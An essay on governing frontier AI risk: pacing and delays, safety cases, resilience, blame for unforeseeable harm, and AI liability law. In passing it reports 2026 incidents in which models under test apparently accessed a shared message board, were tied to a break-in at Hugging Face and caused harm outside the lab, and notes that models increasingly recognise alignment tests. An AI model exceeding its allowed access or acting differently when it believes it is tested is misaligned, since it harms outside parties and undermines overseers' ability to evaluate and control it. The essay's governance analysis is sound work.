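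OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out different safeguards for three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated computing environments. When its own staff use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. When outsiders can use the model, OpenAI also has to protect against large-scale misuse and misalignment.

The August pause is good evidence that OpenAI can stop and change something when it finds a fault. That ability doesn't help much until the fault is found, and the pause is less reassuring about how soon the company finds faults. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

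Anthropic delayed a model even though no incident had prompted it to. In September, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons he gives, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), are better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that define it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on abilities to areas such as alignment.

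By van de Poel's conditions, the companies do fairly well on being able to stop and have improved their monitoring, but they do badly on consent. The organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part in a test and could not withdraw from it. The companies also decide for themselves when to stop and resume, without approval from a democratically legitimate body.

Staged release is also weak against dangers that arise before the first stage is over, because it was designed on the assumption that a model in the laboratory affects nobody outside. In 2026 much of the serious trouble came from models under test, so withholding them from release did not protect the public. Thresholds that apply during development, such as OpenAI's Critical level, address this better than rules about release, provided the company measures a model's abilities soon enough.

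### How much time a delay buys

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, expects the delay to achieve much less. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The company can make up most of the lost time because its other research continues during the delay. The group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

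Amodei has also proposed a waiting period, in which a company would not use a new frontier model to improve later models. He suggests 60 to 90 days as a rule for the whole industry, and Anthropic will try 14 days. Lifland's figures, which assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress, are more favourable here:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
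|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Each delay is longer than a single wait because companies would wait again after each new model, but it is still modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results support Lifland's, but they are not independent evidence because both calculations use the AI Futures Project's model. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", but on these estimates his proposal would gain about a third of a year.

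Counting days may undervalue the six-week delay, because Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve the next model's security and alignment. If 100 people worked on that for six weeks, they would do about eleven and a half years of work. Whether that was enough depends on what they found and fixed, so we can't judge it by the date when dangerous abilities arrive.

People also disagree about how long it will take to learn what they need to know. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, and favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second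 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That claim matters here because a short wait has a high option value only if researchers can learn enough in that time.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can barely see a hand. He thinks the driver has to stop. He first compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, but after seeing the 14-day wait he thought 85 would be fairer.

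Slowing down helps only if the driver can then stop within the distance they can see. On a dry road, a car needs roughly 70 metres to stop from 90 kilometres an hour, including reaction time, and about 28 metres from 50. Slowing to 50 therefore prevents the fall if the driver can see 40 metres ahead, but neither speed is safe if they can see only one metre. In AI development, visibility corresponds to how early developers can detect a dangerous ability or tendency. OpenAI overlooked the shared message board for months, which suggests that developers can't always detect these problems early.

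Pausing alone may not help if other developers continue. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society may need "the option to buy time" but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. This applies option value to policy, since an agreement and a means of checking it take time to prepare and are useful only if they exist before anyone needs them. Fudan University summarises a report with a similar conclusion, that one laboratory would achieve much less by pausing alone than several would by pausing together, if they could verify the pause. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, also favours collective action, along with rules that start now and become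 stricter as people learn from experience.

### Safety cases and what decision-makers understand

Before taking the next step, a developer has to judge whether the previous one went well. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, companies often do this with a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a reactor, a company might argue that the core will stay cool if the main pump fails, and support this with test results for the backup pump and reasons to think that the two pumps won't fail together.

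In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would put the check before the harm, at the stage where the recent trouble began. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. Unlike a reactor's designers, who know what each part is for, AI developers have to make the case for a system that nobody designed in detail.

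A safety case can also look convincing without anybody understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, are concerned about this because companies are in a hurry and AI now helps write the documents. They propose also requiring whoever makes the decision to show that they understand it.

The method has two main parts. An "Understanding Basis" sets out why the available evidence and argument are sufficient for the decision. It must also identify any useful simplifications that aren't literally true and explain why they are close enough to the truth. In a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker then claims to understand four things: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this was the right decision to consider. They must be able to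 reason about each one, explain it, challenge it, revise it, and predict what would happen if something changed. One possible test is to have them defend the case without help from an AI.

The decision-maker may rely on experts, but has to say where and why. They also keep a list of what they do not understand and note whether the decision depends on each item. For example, a manager may not know how a test works, which is harmless if only the result matters and there is good reason to trust it. If the decision depends on an assumption the manager only half understands, the manager must resolve the doubt, find good reason to rely on someone else, or not go ahead.

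Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working beside people. They found that applying it changed the safety argument, the system and even the decision. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows whether they can distinguish real understanding from a rehearsed answer.

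The proposal would make it harder for executives to approve a step based on a report they had barely read. It would do less to prevent unforeseeable harm, because the register can include only gaps that somebody has noticed. Still, a developer who has to write down "we do not know how this model will act when it believes nobody is watching" may find it harder to treat the next step as routine.

### Resilience instead of prediction

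Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want policymakers to depend less on judging each step correctly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis. Insurers have records of similar cases and poker players have a precise model of the game, but AI forecasters have neither. Nobody can be sure whether some policies would raise or lower the risk.

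They therefore recommend resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. It involves preparing before anything goes wrong to limit the damage when something does. A hospital that can work on paper for a week will cope better with a software fault, a cyberattack or a cause that nobody has thought of. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later piece, contrasts resilience with "the false comfort of prediction".

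Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups:

- General strength in society, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- The capacity to respond, including technical expertise in government, research on risks and international cooperation.
- Direct protection that would help whatever AI turns out to be like, such as early warning systems, compulsory reports of harm and protection for whistleblowers.
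- Wide access to AI and competition between its makers, including the release of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

Supporters and critics of rapid development could agree on nearly everything in the first three groups. These measures also make stepwise development safer, since early warnings help people find mistakes and a society with alternatives depends less on any one technology. People can build a backup without estimating the value of an outcome nobody has imagined, which a catch-all in a calculation would require.

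Resilience can help a society recover from a shock, but not from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe from AI with goals of its own speculative, partly because they expect a badly behaved system to fail at less important tasks before anyone trusts it with more important ones. Evidence from 2026 makes that argument less reassuring. Recent models are increasingly able to recognise tests of their alignment, and some did harm outside the laboratory before anyone had approved them for use.

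The other limit concerns the fourth group of measures, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, because anyone may have kept a copy. Releasing open models may well protect society against attackers and monopolies, yet by Collingridge's standard it is one of the hardest steps for a developer to correct. A developer could reduce this conflict by first offering the model only through its own servers, watching how people use it, and publishing the weights once defenders have had time to prepare.

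## Who answers for harm that could not be foreseen

A developer who tests in small steps and stops when something goes wrong may still hurt people in a way nobody foresaw. This raises three questions, which can have different answers: whether the developer was right to go ahead, whether the developer is to blame, and who should pay. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had good reason to sell them in 1930 and were not to blame for damage to the ozone layer that no chemist could have predicted. It could still be fair to make them pay for some of the damage, because they earned the profits. A company that runs a reckless test can be to blame even if it happens to hurt nobody.

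### When ignorance excuses

People are not normally to blame for harm they did in ignorance, because they did not choose to do it. Aristotle accepted this but noted that lawmakers punish people who are responsible for their own ignorance, such as drunkards. Philosophers call such ignorance culpable. In Holly Smith's 1983 example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages its eyes. The doctor means well and does not know the danger, but is at fault for having earlier failed to read a medical journal article that described it.

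Ignorance is culpable in this way only if the person had a duty to look and looking would probably have revealed the danger. Thomas Midgley discovered the lead additive for petrol and later helped to develop CFCs. He knew that lead was poisonous, and had fallen ill from it in 1923. If he had skipped testing CFCs for flammability and toxicity, he would have been to blame for carelessness but not for the ozone hole, because those tests would not have revealed the danger to the ozone layer.

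People can also be to blame for a sincere belief. In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, and lets emigrants sail in it, and the ship sinks. The owner sincerely believed it was safe, but Clifford thought he had no right to believe this on the evidence he had. An AI company that drops a worrying line of tests shortly before a launch is in much the same position, even if its executives sincerely expect no harm.

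Ignorance can also stop being an excuse. In 1975, a year after chemists published their warning about ozone, DuPont advertised in newspapers that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous. In 1988, it announced that it would phase them out. People can argue about when the evidence became good enough, but during those thirteen years the company could no longer say that nobody had thought of the danger.

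### Knowing that something will go wrong

A harder case is a developer who expects a serious accident but has no idea what kind. Suppose the head of an AI company privately thinks that its new system will probably cause one within five years. An accident then happens that nobody had imagined, and the company truthfully says it could not have foreseen that particular accident.

If a company could not have foreseen an accident, it is excused for not taking precautions that would make sense only against that accident. It is still responsible for a bad decision to run the risk, or a failure to prepare for trouble in general, because it already knew enough to do better on both.

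In a 2006 drug trial in London, six healthy volunteers received a new antibody at a dose 500 times smaller than one that animals had tolerated. Within hours all six were seriously ill and their organs began to fail, though they survived. The researchers had not predicted the reaction, but they had given the drug to all six men within a couple of hours. An expert group later recommended giving such a drug to one person first and waiting. This precaution makes sense even when no one can predict a reaction, since researchers run first trials in humans precisely because animal tests can mislead them. The researchers were not to blame for not knowing what the antibody would do, but there is a case for blaming them for exposing six people so quickly. Other researchers also worked this way, which excuses them somewhat, but less than their ignorance of the drug's effects does.

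Critics of this view can object that everyone expects surprises from a large project, so nobody could ever plead ignorance. Everyone does have this very general knowledge, but it gives them little reason to act differently. The maker of a new refrigerator also knows that something may go wrong. But a reasonable person who expected a *serious* accident within five years would prepare for it or reconsider the project. If the company did prepare, and had good reasons to go ahead, it is not to blame even though it expected harm, but it may still owe the victims compensation.

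### Moral luck

Dupuy and Grinbaum describe a man who drives home from a party knowing that he has drunk too much. It is raining, he brakes too late for a red light, and the car skids past the pedestrian crossing. The law and most people will judge him far more harshly if he kills a child on the crossing than if it is empty, even though he drove equally badly in both cases.

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced the term "moral luck" in 1976 for cases in which our moral judgement of people depends on things they could not control. Nagel thought such cases expose a conflict in our ideas about blame. We believe people are to blame only for what they control, but applying this consistently would leave very little to blame them for, because nobody controls their upbringing or the situations they face.

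In a variant of the story, the driver is sober and has done nothing wrong, but the child still dies. Williams called what such a driver feels *agent-regret*. It differs from a bystander's sorrow, and we would think badly of a driver who felt only that sorrow. Agent-regret may be a recognition that the driver now owes the family something, such as an apology or help, and it need not involve guilt. The idea applies quite well to the developer of a technology that does unforeseeable harm.

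Dupuy and Grinbaum contrast the driver with someone betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn in which two thirds of the balls are black. Black is the right bet even if a white ball comes out. They think moral judgement, by contrast, depends on the outcome, and that a society developing powerful technology is like the driver. It may cause a catastrophe or find a way to avoid one, and "judgement can only be retrospective".

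Williams had made a similar argument about a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. Only success could justify the choice, and the painter cannot know beforehand whether he will succeed. If an injury on the voyage ended the project, it would not show that he was wrong to try, but discovering that he had no talent would. Williams added that even success might not answer his family's complaint. Similarly, if a technology turns out well, that might not answer the complaint of people its developers endangered without asking them.

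If a gamble on a new technology could be justified only by its result, nobody could use that justification when deciding whether to take the gamble. This view would also justify a reckless company that was lucky but not a careful one that was unlucky. Clifford rejected it, saying that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

Results are evidence of how careful a developer was. Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, while the other half are careless and have a 10 percent chance. After a disaster, the probability that the developer was careless rises from 50 percent to 91 percent (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01)). If there is no disaster, it falls only to 48 percent. So it is reasonable to suspect and investigate a developer after a disaster, but a good result is hardly any evidence that the developer was careful.

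### Exposing people to harm that nobody can describe

Patients who consent to an operation expect the surgeon to tell them what might go wrong. Nobody can do this for an unknown harm, but people can agree to face unknown harms if they understand that they are doing so. The London volunteers could have accepted that a first human trial might bring surprises, even though no one could have warned them of that particular reaction. But someone who agrees to try a small dose of a new drug has not agreed to whatever might follow, and can reasonably expect the researchers to watch closely and stop early.

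Consent also covers only the person who gives it. People who bought spray cans in 1960 may have accepted some risk to themselves, but they could not accept it for everyone else the ozone layer protects. A public vote only partly makes up for this.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing people to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but nearly all of them gain from being able to drive. Even when a technology's harms are unknown, people can partly check whether it meets this standard by asking who will benefit from it and who will be exposed to it. The check is incomplete because whether the system works to someone's advantage depends partly on the unknown harms.

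A promise of compensation makes a gamble fairer, since the developer then can't keep the gains and leave the losses to whoever is unlucky. But it doesn't give the developer permission to take the gamble. If it did, a rich enough company could buy the right to endanger anybody. Money also can't compensate the dead, and victims can claim it only if somebody can trace the harm to its cause.

Future people can't consent, vote or sue a company that closed a century earlier. Derek Parfit pointed out a further difficulty, the non-identity problem. A powerful technology changes which people are born, so someone it harms in 2150 would probably never have existed without it, and it is hard to say that it made that person worse off. Parfit thought that choosing to develop such a technology could still be wrong, because other people could have lived better lives instead. That seems right, and developers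 can know that people in 2150 will need an ozone layer without knowing who those people will be. Future people also have an interest in cures and knowledge, so their claims do not always favour restraint.

### The development-risk defence

In many legal systems, victims who sue for negligence must show that someone failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. If the harm was unforeseeable, they bear the loss themselves. Under strict liability, a company pays whether or not it was at fault. European governments adopted strict liability for defective products in a 1985 directive, partly because of thalidomide. But they added a *development-risk defence*, which frees a producer from liability if it can prove that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of sale.

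Supporters of the defence feared that insurers could not price unknown harms and that companies would hold back new products. Opponents replied that somebody always bears the loss, and that a company can bear it more easily than an injured person because it can spread the loss across its customers. If a company sells ten million units that do €20 million of harm, the loss is €2 a unit. The directive let each country choose whether to keep the defence, and Finland and Luxembourg dropped it for all products.

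Judges have read the defence narrowly. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not the producer or its industry had it. In 2001 an English court heard claims from patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood authorities had known that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to show which. The judge decided that the defence covers only unknown dangers, so a producer who knows of a danger is liable even if it can't find the affected items. This settles part of the hard case, because not knowing where a known kind of harm will occur is no defence. A producer who expects harm but doesn't know what kind could probably still use the defence.

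The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the old rules and keeps the defence.

| | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Movable goods and electricity; lawyers disputed whether software counted | Also expressly includes software |
| Knowledge that counts for the defence | At the time of sale | At the time of sale or while the manufacturer controls the product |
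| Defects that arise after sale | Producer not liable | Manufacturer liable if they come from software, or from missing safety updates, within its control |
| Evidence | Victim proves the defect, the damage and the link between them | The same, but companies must disclose relevant evidence, and courts presume a defect or link in some complex cases |
| Time limit for claims | 10 years after sale | 10 years, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear |

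A manufacturer counts as controlling a product as long as it can supply updates. If a company sells an AI tutor in 2027 and researchers discover in 2029 that it harms some pupils, the company could no longer rely only on what scientists knew in 2027 if it could still update the tutor, although its lawyers could dispute this because of the word "or" in the directive. Judges must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The longer time limit helps people whose illness develops slowly, but mesothelioma often appears more than 25 years after exposure to asbestos.

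The new rules cover products that companies first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the old directive covered only products sold before that date, so neither would have applied to anything first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. Each country also has to pass its own law, and not all were on time. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

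The new directive would not have helped most victims of the AI incidents of 2026. It compensates individuals but not companies, and it excludes property used only for work. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it shows that it had neither sold the product nor put it into service, which would often be true of a model under test. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including harm during testing. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back.

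### Proposals to make AI developers liable

In the United States, three members of Congress released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. It has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that another proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

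The wording of the SAFE AI Act matters because unintended actions include those the developer foresaw, those it should have foreseen and those nobody could have foreseen. Under a rule that covers all three, victims don't have to prove what engineers could have known about a system they don't fully understand themselves.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would instead use an existing American doctrine, strict liability for activities such as blasting that stay dangerous however careful people are. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) offers states a model bill that does this for catastrophic harm. But courts usually apply the doctrine only to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In 1954 the Washington Supreme Court held that a company was not strictly liable when its blasting frightened mother mink into killing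 their young. So unless lawmakers wrote the rule more broadly, it could fail to cover an unforeseeable harm from AI.

Strict liability also works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a system would earn its developer $100 million but has a 2 percent chance of doing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, so a developer who had to pay for all of it would not go ahead. If the developer has only $1 billion to lose, its expected payment is $20 million, and the project looks profitable. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, adds that strict liability might curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

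Liability can also discourage companies from learning about dangers. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of lawsuits to make AI developers less willing to investigate and disclose new risks, and concludes that governments need to regulate before harm occurs. The development-risk defence could make this worse. It depends on what scientists could discover, but outsiders can learn little about an unreleased model that only its developer can study. If the developer doesn't look for dangers, other scientists won't know about them either. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by denying the defence to any company that had not let independent researchers test its model.

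### Duties that do not depend on prediction

Developers can still watch for harms they can't predict, but AI companies have sometimes been slow to notice trouble. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face until nearly a week afterwards. A company that fails to monitor its product is to blame for remaining unaware of the harm, even if it could not have foreseen it.

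A developer should disclose what it finds, because others may be able to protect themselves or may have seen the same thing. As outlined, the SAFE AI Act would require AI companies to report incidents, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A duty to report works best if a company loses more by failing to report than by reporting, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry.

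Developers also have a duty to recall or repair a product once they learn it is dangerous. They should therefore keep recall possible from the start, or have better evidence of safety before taking a step they can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

Finally, a developer should make sure that it can pay. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that companies have no reason to insure against harm to others unless they expect to be liable for it, and that some AI risks are hard for insurers to model. Insurance against unknown harm is possible, however, as with medicines in Germany. Since 1978, drug makers there have had to pay for certain injuries, up to a fixed limit, even if science could not have discovered the danger. They must also hold insurance or a bank guarantee to cover these payments. The limit lets insurers calculate the most they could lose without knowing what the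 harm will be. If no solvent company can pay the victims, the new European directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes, preferably without using public money.
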